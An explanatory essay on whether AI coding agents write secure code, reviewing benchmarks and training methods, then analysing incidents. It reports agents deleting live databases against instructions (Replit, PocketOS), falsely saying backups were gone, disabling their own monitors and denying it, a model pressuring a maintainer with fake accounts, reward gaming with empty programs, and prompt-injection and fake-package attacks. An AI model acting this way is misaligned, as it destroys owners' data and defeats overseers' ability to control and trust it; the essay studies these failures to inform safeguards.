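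Even tasks that test for the same weakness can differ greatly in difficulty. Santos de Moura and colleagues saw the clearest improvement, in every family, on server-side request forgery, but the agents in the Last Secure Code Benchmark almost never avoided it. The problem is much easier to notice in a ten-line function whose only danger is a suspicious web address than in a large application with many ways for an attacker to get in.

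These figures don't measure how often an agent's everyday changes contain a flaw. Every task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark involves a place where code has already had a flaw, while most everyday changes, such as moving a button, give an attacker little to exploit. In this respect, the benchmark overstates the danger of a typical change. It may also understate the danger of the code it counts as secure, because its tests replay attacks on one known flaw and the code could contain others.

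Eight of the paper's fifteen authors belong to the team behind Qwen, one of the models tested, and a Qwen model helped write the tests and specifications. Any favouritism was probably small, since five security experts reviewed the material and Qwen3.8-Max finished third. A bigger limitation is that even the October tests predate the newest models, which will do somewhat better if the trend on CWEval continues. The requests also didn't mention security, which lowers the scores, but the code for most tasks was still insecure when the researchers added a sentence asking for secure code.

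### Do people write safer code?

Most of these benchmarks have no human score, which is a serious gap if the alternative to an agent is a programmer. People presumably wrote most of the original flaws in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. The original code would score zero because the researchers kept only code that failed the security tests. This doesn't show that programmers are worse than agents, because nobody counted the code that people got right. A fair comparison would give programmers the same specifications and hidden tests as agents.

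Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, made the best direct comparison so far, using a different method. They collected 787,562 functions that people had written in open-source projects, gave three AI models the description and first line of each, and had the models write their own versions. They then ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on everything. Semgrep flagged at least one security problem in these shares of the functions:

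| Language | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In Python and Java, Semgrep flagged code from all three models more often than human code, though Qwen's margin in Python is tiny. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), covered only these two languages and found the same. The results for C are mixed. People wrote more of the classic overflow bugs, in which a program writes past the end of its memory, while the models wrote more race conditions, in which an attacker changes something between when a program checks it and when it uses it. Qwen looks safest in C partly because Semgrep couldn't flag anything in the 16% of its functions that were empty or unreadable.

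The models' functions are also about half as long as the human ones. Dividing the number of findings by the average length gives roughly 8 findings per thousand lines of human C code and between 11 and 25 for the models. The models do worse per line in all three languages. Neither measure is clearly the right one, since Improta and colleagues suspect that the models' code is shorter partly because it leaves out error handling and unusual cases.

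These percentages are far below those in the Last Secure Code Benchmark because most ordinary functions contain nothing an attacker could exploit, and because static analysis misses many weaknesses. In one earlier test described by Santos de Moura and colleagues, an analysis tool found the expected weakness in 18% of Copilot's code samples, while people who read the same samples found it in 74%. Static analysis also raises false alarms. Improta and colleagues didn't test whether the AI versions worked.

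The comparison has two further problems. First, the models are old. The OpenAI model used for Python and Java was GPT-3.5, and current agents have long surpassed the other two code models. Second, the human code came from projects whose developers knew the surrounding program and may have repaired flaws over the years, while the models saw only a description and had one attempt. The researchers also ran a small check with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks chosen because they tend to produce problems. Semgrep flagged about a third of its answers. This shows that newer models still make such mistakes, but it doesn't show whether people make fewer.

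Evidence from everyday work with agents is thinner but points the same way. *SWE-chat* (2026) draws on real sessions between developers and coding agents. In some sessions the developer was vibe coding, which means saying what the software should do and leaving the code to the agent. The saved changes from vibe coding introduced flaws that Semgrep could detect at about 3.8 times the rate of changes that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of changes that people and agents wrote together. These ratios imply that the shared work introduced such flaws at only about 1.2 times the human rate.

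This doesn't establish that human involvement makes code more secure, because developers choose which work to hand over entirely, so the three groups may differ in other ways. Developers may hand over mostly quick projects where security matters little to them, or kinds of software in which Semgrep flags more problems. Experiments that assign people to work with or without an AI assistant avoid this problem. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that two such experiments reached partly conflicting conclusions. In one, by Perry and colleagues, the people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Both experiments tested older assistants rather than agents that carry out a whole task by themselves.

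## Why is the code insecure, and can prompts or training fix it?

Researchers have suggested four main causes of insecure AI-written code. Models learn from public code that contains flaws, they sometimes reproduce a particular flawed program from memory, their training rewards passing tests, and the people who give them tasks leave out the security rules. Most of the evidence is indirect. The causes also overlap, as one failed task from the Last Secure Code Benchmark shows.

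### An importer that passed every functional test

The task came from a Java program that stores settings for other software. The agent had to rebuild the part that exports settings to a ZIP archive and imports them from one. Each file in the archive is in YAML, a text format that can hold lines such as "timeout: 30". The specification required the importer to read each file as YAML, but the agent could choose how.

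Kimi-K3 passed the text to the YAML library's default loader, which reads settings but also creates Java objects of whatever type the file names, even if doing so writes to the server's disk or contacts another machine. Anyone who can upload an archive can therefore make the server do things its owner never intended. The code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Three of the hostile archives created files on the server, and the fourth made it contact an outside address.

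Kimi-K3 had tested its work quite thoroughly. Wu, Ge and colleagues describe how it wrote its own checks, found that the importer would report success on a corrupt archive while importing nothing, and fixed the problem. All 33 of its final checks passed, but none used a malicious archive. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the library's safe loader, which rejects such object names, and their code passed the same functional tests. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same mistake as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version didn't compile.

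### Where the flaws could come from

Blain and Noiseux (2026) argue in *Broken by Default* that models write insecure code because they learn from insecure public code. Their main example is C code that reserves memory for a list of numbers by multiplying the length of the list by the size of one number. If the list is long enough, the result is too big to store and wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. They say most C code on the internet doesn't check for this, and none of the seven models they tested consistently added a check.

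They didn't examine any training data, so this is only a hypothesis. It gets some support from a study Kadam cites, in which Asare and colleagues gave Copilot the situations where programmers had introduced real C and C++ flaws. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix. The importer may be another case, since the default loader is the shortest to write and so is probably common in public code.

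There is more direct evidence that models copy particular programs from memory. Security experts working with Wu, Ge and colleagues read 20 failed attempts by each of the six models. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code, including the flaw, and occasionally loosened a strict check. Claude Fable 5 did the most word-for-word copying. In one task, from the image library libheif, the code had to follow a list of references that might be empty. Five models handled the empty list, but GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code like the flawed original, and its code crashed on every malformed image in the tests.

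But copying is probably not the main cause. The models had presumably never seen the company code behind the benchmark's 35 Java cases, including the importer, yet they secured only 17.8% of the Java tasks, compared with 21% of all tasks. The comparison is rough because the Java cases include more of the weaknesses that models handle badly, but the models clearly still wrote insecure code when they had no original to copy. They would have no original for the online shop's new password-reset page either.

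Training is another plausible cause. Developers of coding models use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on passing functional tests, code with a safe YAML loader scores no higher than code with an unsafe one. Wu, Ge and colleagues say only that this "could be" a cause, but their results are consistent with it. It would explain why the agents did best on memory safety, where a mistake can crash a program and fail an ordinary test, and worst on information exposure, which ordinary tests rarely detect. For most models, the secure attempts also took about as many steps as the vulnerable ones, so the agents that wrote secure code weren't adding a separate security check at the end.

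Missing instructions would produce much the same pattern. One task came from LocalAI, an application that runs AI models. Six agents had to write code that fetches whatever a user-supplied address points to, which can be a file on the server. The specification explained how to fetch the file but not which files were off limits. The real fix was a single check that the file is inside the folder for models. All six left it out, so a user could read the server's private files.

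The importer is different because it didn't need an extra rule. No owner would want a settings file to create arbitrary objects on the server, so a model that knew about the danger could have avoided it without asking the owner.

### Do models lack the knowledge, or fail to use it?

The reason the code is insecure affects which remedies can work. A reminder can prompt a model to use what it knows, but it can't teach the model anything new.

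Blain and Noiseux tested this by asking five models to review their own code, 89 programs in total. Each program had a proven flaw: Z3, a mathematical solver, had found specific inputs that trigger it. The models recognised 70 of the programs as vulnerable (78.7%), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models had the knowledge but failed to apply it when writing code.

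The result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. The models received only vulnerable code and were asked to look for vulnerabilities. A model that answered "vulnerable" every time would have scored 100%, so the result means little without a false-alarm rate. The models are also old, and Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool identified the flaws.

Models give less reliable answers when asked how confident they are. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) asked three small or older models to estimate the chance that their own code was secure, and found them generally overconfident. When asked to repair vulnerable code, the models rarely replaced an unsafe function with a safe one, which is the kind of change the importer needed. Their repairs also often broke something else.

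Models sometimes write insecure code even when they can identify it as insecure. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes models that added comments such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" to insecure code they had written.

Wu, Ge and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Blain and Noiseux. They reran four models on all 450 tasks with one added sentence, which asked for code that works and is also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". These are the shares of tasks for which the code was both working and secure:

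| Model | Without the sentence | With it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | +21.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | +1.1 |

The share of code that worked barely changed. The code for most tasks remained insecure, so Wu, Ge and colleagues infer that the models still lack secure-coding knowledge.

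The improvement is better evidence for the opposite view, because the added sentence contained no technical information, yet GPT-5.6-Sol secured about 97 more tasks with it. The model must already have known how to secure most of these, or been able to work it out. The tasks that stayed insecure are harder to interpret. The model may not have known the defence, or it may have failed to notice that the defence applied, used it incorrectly, or needed a rule that the specification didn't give. For the three models that improved, success reached about 50% on path handling, memory safety and deserialization (the importer's type of flaw). It stayed near zero on information exposure and server-side request forgery, where the defence often depends on an unstated rule.

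Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested models' knowledge of secure coding with 6,382 questions based on published rules, then separately tested the code the models wrote. Models that understood the rules better also wrote more secure code, but not all of their knowledge carried over into the code. Some programs followed the relevant principle but were still open to attack. For example, a program might check a file's name but not where a link with that name leads. Part of the gap may simply be that answering a question is easier than writing a program.

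The better explanation for well-known flaws such as the importer's seems to be that models fail to use knowledge they have. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author as the benchmark, also concluded that models already have the knowledge and that suitable training can bring it out. *Fortifying LLM-Based Code Generation with Graph-Based Reasoning on Secure Coding Practices* (2025) compares this failure to the long-standing gap between what programmers know about security and what they do.

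### How much can a prompt fix?

Adding a one-sentence reminder takes almost no effort, so a gain of 15 to 21 points makes it worthwhile. However, 41% of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts with the reminder still produced code that worked but was vulnerable, compared with 64% without it. A team that relied on the reminder alone would still merge a lot of vulnerable code on tasks like these.

Older models gained less from security reminders. In a small test by Blain and Noiseux, an instruction to follow security best practices lowered the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, but made almost no difference for memory allocation. Newer models may make better use of a reminder. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) notes that a reminder in the BaxBench study helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not others. That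 can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved even at its highest reasoning setting.

Andročec tested a more detailed prompt on complete applications. He wrote 100 specifications for web applications and gave each to two agents, Claude Code and Codex, with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph named specific measures, such as storing passwords in a form that is hard to reverse and preventing users from opening each other's records. Security scanners then checked all 400 applications.

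With the paragraph of advice, the scanners reported between 13 and 14 problems per application, down from about 20. Serious problems in the code the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54. The reduction was about the same for both agents, so the benefit isn't specific to one product.

As a side effect, the paragraph also led the agents to add more libraries, which are packages of code written by other people. The number that each application directly requested doubled from about three to more than six. Serious warnings about libraries with known flaws rose from 198 to 344, enough to raise the total number of serious findings. Many of the added libraries weren't needed. In 38 comparable pairs of applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of the applications built with the paragraph included login or session software, compared with 17 of those built without it.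 The agents had apparently read "secure session cookies" as a request to build sessions.

Most of the extra warnings came from three libraries and the tools needed to install them. Twelve applications used only alternatives to these libraries and had no serious library warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three averaged about five. Naming the alternatives in the prompt would probably help, though Andročec didn't assign the libraries at random and twelve is a small group.

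The experiment measured what scanners report, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the problems. Much of the improvement was in standard settings, such as security headers (instructions that tell a browser to block certain attacks). An agent can set these correctly whenever it builds an application from scratch, but there may be none left to fix when it changes one rule in an existing program. Andročec points to SusVibes, where agents worked on existing projects and hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem.

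For the shop, a prompt stating that the reset page must show the same message for every address would probably improve security more than a general request for it, but someone has to think of that rule first.

### Training models to write secure code

Developers can also try to train models to write secure code without being asked. Early methods trained a model on vulnerable and repaired versions of the same program. The two versions often differ by only a few words, so some researchers concentrated the training on those words.

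Wu, Du and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They had an AI model turn collections of known flaws into 24,000 ordinary-looking tasks likely to produce the same flaws. They also trained a second model to detect whether a program contains the flaw its task was meant to elicit. The model being trained to write code then attempted the tasks and received a score for each answer.

A score based only on the detector would be easy to exploit, because an empty program contains no flaws. Wu, Du and colleagues therefore compared each answer with the one the model gave before training:

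score = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

A response gets 1 point for correct formatting and 2 points for code that the detector considers secure. It gets 1 point if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original answer, and loses 2 points if the program is less than half as long or more than 50% longer. A similarity score from 0 to 1 compares the structure of the two programs.

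If the model repairs a flaw while keeping the length about the same and the similarity at 0.8, it scores 1 + 2 + 1 + (2 × 1 × 1.8) = 7.6. A vulnerable answer of normal length scores 2. An empty answer in the right format, with a similarity of 0, scores 1 + 2 − 2 + (2 × −2 × 1) = −3, which is lower than the score for the vulnerable answer.

The gains were small. The main measure, which counts working code only if it is also secure, rose from 20.0% to 21.9% for CodeLlama-7B, from 28.4% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 32.5% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Two earlier training methods had lowered it by 14% to 54% of its starting value, because their models wrote safer code that worked much less often.

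A model can still learn to satisfy the detector without securing its code. In tests on four collections of code, only 59% of the programs this detector flagged were vulnerable, and it missed 19% of the vulnerable ones. The score also rewards resemblance to an earlier answer and doesn't measure whether the program works. Some of the gain may depend on how one measures security. The three models gained an average of 4.4 points on the benchmark that uses a rule-based detector, but only 1.5 on CWEval, which runs attacks. CodeLlama got slightly worse on CWEval.

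Other researchers combine security with functional tests in the score. Sijwali and Saha (2026) did this in *SecureCodeRL*, but their analysis tool found no security problems in the small evaluation, so they couldn't show an improvement. Kadam describes a more worrying case, in which a model trained only on code-quality scores learned to submit empty programs or comments.

### What remains when every method gets the same budget

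Many techniques call a model several times, so some of their benefit may come just from the extra attempts. In the October 2026 re-evaluation, Kadam compared them with a simple alternative that generates several answers, discards those that fail the visible tests, and keeps the one with the fewest warnings from analysis tools.

With four calls each, none of the methods based on quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, an AI reviewer or retrieved examples clearly beat this alternative on any security measure. Repeatedly sending the tools' warnings back to the model did better, but only on the warnings themselves. The same was true of extra training, including reinforcement learning that rewarded code for passing tests and producing no warnings. For Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, reinforcement learning lowered the share of programs with a security warning from 35.6% to 27.7%. On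 tests that run attacks, the share of code that both worked and was secure went from 55.4% to 56.2% on CWEval and from 40.1% to 38.2% on BaxBench, changes that are both within the margin of error.

Kadam found the same pattern in a wider comparison. Of 29 published techniques meant to improve security, 23 produced fewer warnings than the simple alternative, but only six produced a higher share of working and secure code on CWEval. A team that judges techniques by scanner warnings could easily adopt one that doesn't stop attackers.

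Choosing a stronger model made more difference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75% on CWEval in a single attempt, well above the best result for either Gemma model after extra training. But Kadam's training experiments made only light adjustments to mid-sized models, so they don't show what a leading AI company could achieve by rewarding attack-resistant code throughout training. Code that only looks safe would be less likely to earn a reward based on real attacks, but someone would have to build working attacks for a very large number of tasks.

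If ordinary coding practice taught security, models specialised for coding should write safer code than general-purpose models, but there is little evidence so far that they do. In Veracode's tests, coding models scored 51% and general-purpose models 52%. These averages don't adjust for the models' age or size, which could hide a benefit from specialisation, but there is no sign of a large one. Wu, Du and colleagues tested how well models recognise flaws in existing code. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a coding model, found 43% of the vulnerable programs, and the general-purpose Qwen3-14B found 55%. This is also weak evidence, because the general-purpose model is newer.

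### Rules that only the owner can supply

Better training could plausibly fix the importer, because the safe loader is right for almost any program that accepts settings from strangers. It could also teach an agent to confine file access to one folder unless told otherwise. The same goes for the reset page's identical message, which is a widely recommended default.

Other rules have no correct default. Suppose the shop also sells goods for independent traders. A trader may need a customer's address to send a parcel, but the shop has to decide whether the trader can still see it a year later. It also has to decide whether support staff may read private messages, and whether one member of a household may see what another has ordered. Two shops could reasonably decide these questions differently, and they would then need different code.

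The agents in the Last Secure Code Benchmark had no one to ask, so they had to guess or leave the rule out. On a real project, an agent could propose a rule and ask the owner to confirm it. Knowing more about security would help the agent notice the question, but the answer depends on what the shop has promised its customers, what the law requires and how much risk the owner will accept.

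## What has gone wrong when agents acted without a person's decision?

An agent's wrong guess about a privacy rule may do no harm until an attacker finds the flaw, but if the agent can also reach a live system, a wrong guess can do harm in seconds. In the best-documented incidents, at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS, an agent deleted something that people were using, apparently without anyone approving the deletion.

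### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit lets people build and run applications by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. The app's database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, he had spent nine days and more than 100 hours on the work when the agent deleted all of these records.

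Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions also required the agent to show him each proposed change and wait for permission. During the freeze, the agent queried the database and the result looked empty. Without asking first, it then ran "npm run db:push", a command that usually changes a database's structure to match the code, and the live records were gone.

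The agent then said that a rollback was impossible and that no backups existed. Both statements were false and could have made the loss permanent, but Lemkin restored the data himself. He could have checked the claim about rollback, because Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack (2025), lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. He later told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

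The lasting damage was therefore small. heise online describes the app as a demonstration, though one with real data, and says Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, roughly the time he had spent on the whole experiment.

Much of the coverage repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what happened, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and it may have little to do with what produced the command. The agent had also just been wrong about the backups.

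Two facts about the set-up help explain what happened. Replit used a single database for previewing, testing and running an app, so any experiment could touch live records. The freeze was only a written instruction, and SaaStr found no way to enforce one on Replit. The agent could therefore proceed without approval, and it did so even though a human appeared to be in the loop.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones, and Replit's *Data recovery* now describes a recovery method for each. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

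| Question | Replit, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| What could the agent reach? | The app's only database, live records included |
| What had a person approved? | Building the app, but no changes during the freeze |
| What could nobody undo? | The lost working time; the data came back |
| What would have stopped it? | A separate test database, or a freeze enforced by the platform |

### Amazon's agent Kiro

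Amazon's engineers use Kiro, a coding agent that the company also sells. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes to a system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system runs.

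Rebuilding a test system from scratch can be sensible because it often clears a fault nobody can find, but rebuilding a live system leaves customers without service until the work is finished.

Amazon said in a published rebuttal that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorisation before any action, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

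The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and it did not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. They disagree over what to call the cause. Amazon is right that a person or conventional tool with the same role could have done the same damage, but the role explains only why the deletion was possible. A conventional script deletes an environment because somebody wrote an instruction to do so, whereas Kiro, if the Financial Times is right, chose to delete it without one. An engineer with the same permissions might have done the same, though most would probably have considered the effect on customers first.

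It is still unclear whether anyone approved Kiro's plan. If Kiro asks for approval by default, somebody either turned that setting off or approved the plan. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, which suggests the setting was off, but Amazon hasn't confirmed this. Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for production access, so presumably such review had not been mandatory before. The Stack noted that the company didn't explain who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

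The Financial Times reported another outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the outage affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. This denial is about where the outage happened, and does not settle whether AI contributed to it.

| Question | Kiro, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| What could the agent reach? | A live environment, with permission to delete it |
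| What had a person approved? | Letting Kiro make changes; approval of the deletion itself is unconfirmed |
| What could nobody undo? | 13 hours of interruption, by the Financial Times's account |
| What would have stopped it? | A second person's approval, or a role without the power to delete |

### The dispute over Amazon's shop

A few weeks later, the same argument arose about Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week in March, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document about them. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was deleted before the meeting for which the document was written. According to The Decoder's *Amazon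 makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the newspaper also reported a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change.

Amazon denied most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had not introduced a new approval requirement for engineers who use AI. It repeated to Fortune (2026) that junior engineers did not need senior sign-off.

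These denials are narrow. An AI tool can contribute to an outage without writing any code, and in the incident that Amazon acknowledges, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company can also require more review from everyone without singling out AI users. NDTV, citing internal documents that Business Insider obtained, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers needed two reviews before deploying a change. According to CNBC, the executive in charge, Dave Treadwell, wrote about adding "controlled friction" to the most critical deployments.

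Amazon seems to have tightened human review of important changes. The evidence that AI caused most of the outages is much weaker, because the sentence may have been deleted for being embarrassing or for being wrong. It is still unclear whether the sign-off rule ever existed in the form the Financial Times described.

The wiki incident also differs in type from the Kiro one, because a person made the decision, using wrong information from an AI tool. Another approval would have helped only if the approver had known that the wiki was out of date.

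### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software with which car-rental firms handle bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events of Friday 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a popular coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The sequence was short:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, the test copy of the system, when it met login details that didn't match.
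2. It set out to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. To do that it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The volume held the production database, and Railway's system obeyed immediately. The volume's backups disappeared too.

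The deletion took nine seconds. Somebody watching the screen would hardly have had time to read the request.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete data. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits the sequence of events, but it deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

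The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

The deleted data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side and confirms that the customer has all its data. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

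PocketOS couldn't have counted on this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion only if they had made it in the dashboard, the web page that people use. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions made through the programming interface.

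Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab answers that customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that the process didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the broadest access. A token limited to staging would have protected the production data. But Crane had wanted a token only for managing domains, and none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to a single kind of operation.

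| Question | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| What could the agent reach? | Everything in the Railway account, through a token left in a file |
| What had a person approved? | A routine task in staging |
| What could nobody undo? | The disrupted weekend; Railway recovered the data |
| What would have stopped it? | A token that couldn't delete production data, or required approval for deletions |

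### Would approval have helped, or was narrower access enough?

Limiting each agent to the access its job required (least privilege) would have prevented both the Replit and PocketOS deletions, even if nobody had been watching. Neither agent needed live data. An agent building an app can work on test records, and one working in staging doesn't need a key to production.

Kiro's case is harder because an agent needs some access to a live system to fix it. The engineers could have withheld permission to delete, which would have been fine for most repairs, but sometimes rebuilding is the right repair. Someone then has to weigh the fault against hours without service. A colleague asked to approve deleting a live environment would have had a simple question to answer, and the answer would have depended on things an agent may not know, such as who needs the service that day. I expect approval to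 work best for requests like this one, which are rare, serious and easy to understand.

Requiring approval would have been less certain to work at Replit. The command's name includes "push" but no word for deletion, and someone who builds software by describing it may well not know what the command does. The PocketOS request did specify the deletion of a volume, and Crane would probably have refused because he hadn't asked for any deletion. But the request identified the volume only by a string of characters, so an approver who shared the agent's belief that the volume belonged to staging might have approved the deletion.

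Written rules failed in both cases. PocketOS's project rules, like Lemkin's instructions, told the agent not to take this kind of action. Crane also cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent kept running commands. A Cursor employee later acknowledged a critical bug. Crane concludes that the systems an agent calls must enforce the limits, because a model may not follow written instructions. Railway's 48-hour delay is one such limit. It gives a person on the loop two days instead of nine seconds to notice a deletion, without requiring approval or removing access.

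### Agents that weakened the checks on themselves

A person on the loop relies on monitoring, which an agent with enough access can change. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) summarises two such cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 from its internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system under an instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't done so.

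The first agent may have taken the ban on messages as a reason to silence the alerts, but that is a guess. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, and it hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. It had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several other cases.

The practical consequence for the pipeline is much the same under either explanation. If the agent that builds the online shop can edit the shop's alerts, the engineer watching for failed logins may see no alerts and conclude that all is well. Asking the agent isn't a reliable check either, as the false denial shows. Keeping the monitor where the agent can't edit it would help in both cases, and it doesn't require anyone to approve individual changes.

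An AI agent can try to pressure the person who approves its changes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described an example in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

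The test conditions were unusual, because the model had internet access and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Ordinary coding agents work under tighter limits, so the incident is weak evidence of how often they would behave this way. But when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour is harder to interpret.

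Here the model tried to influence the person whose approval mattered, whereas the agents in the Replit and PocketOS cases never consulted that person. A maintainer who sees several accounts calling for a change may take them for several independent people, so human approval is a weaker safeguard if the agent can supply the evidence the human relies on.

### How outsiders can steer an unattended pipeline

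Agents can also do harm when a stranger directs them through prompt injection. The shop's monitoring agent, for example, might read customers' bug reports, any of which could contain instructions written for the agent rather than the staff. If the agent follows them, the consequences depend on what it has permission to do. An agent that can only sort reports may mislabel a few, while one that can also change, merge and release code may release the stranger's changes to the live shop.

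A person reviewing the merge could ask why a report about a broken button led to a change in the login code. But that review comes too late if the harm happens while the agent is running commands. Action approval covers that stage, as does denying powerful credentials to any agent that reads text from strangers.

Attackers can also target the coding tool itself. McLaughlin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, reports that a hacker uploaded malicious code to Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, with instructions to delete data from customers' computers. Such an attack can reach many companies at once, and customers who review every pull request are still exposed, because the instructions arrive with the tool and never appear in the customers' own code.

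Attackers can also reach agents through software packages. Models sometimes invent plausible names for packages that don't exist. Usually the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish a harmful package under one of them. The next agent to invent that name installs the package and runs the attacker's code.

Functional tests may not reveal the problem, because the package can also do its advertised job. A human reviewer might notice an unfamiliar name, but probably not reliably when a change adds many packages, and Andročec's security prompt led agents to add more of them. A list of permitted packages would block an invented name without anyone having to notice it, and a person would need to decide only when an agent requests a package that isn't on the list.

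### What incident reports cannot show

These incidents can't be used to estimate how risky it is to let an agent work alone, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Rojas reports that agents have opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub, but a pull request is only a proposal. The relevant number is how often agents have had unsupervised access to live systems. Ten disasters would be scandalous if there had been ten thousand such runs, but might be a better record than that of human administrators if there had been a billion.

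The record of failures caused by people is missing as well. People also delete production databases, and conventional automation fails without AI. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) mentions a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, among others, and that Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software. That outage did far more damage than the Kiro incident. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company has released no data that would let outsiders check.

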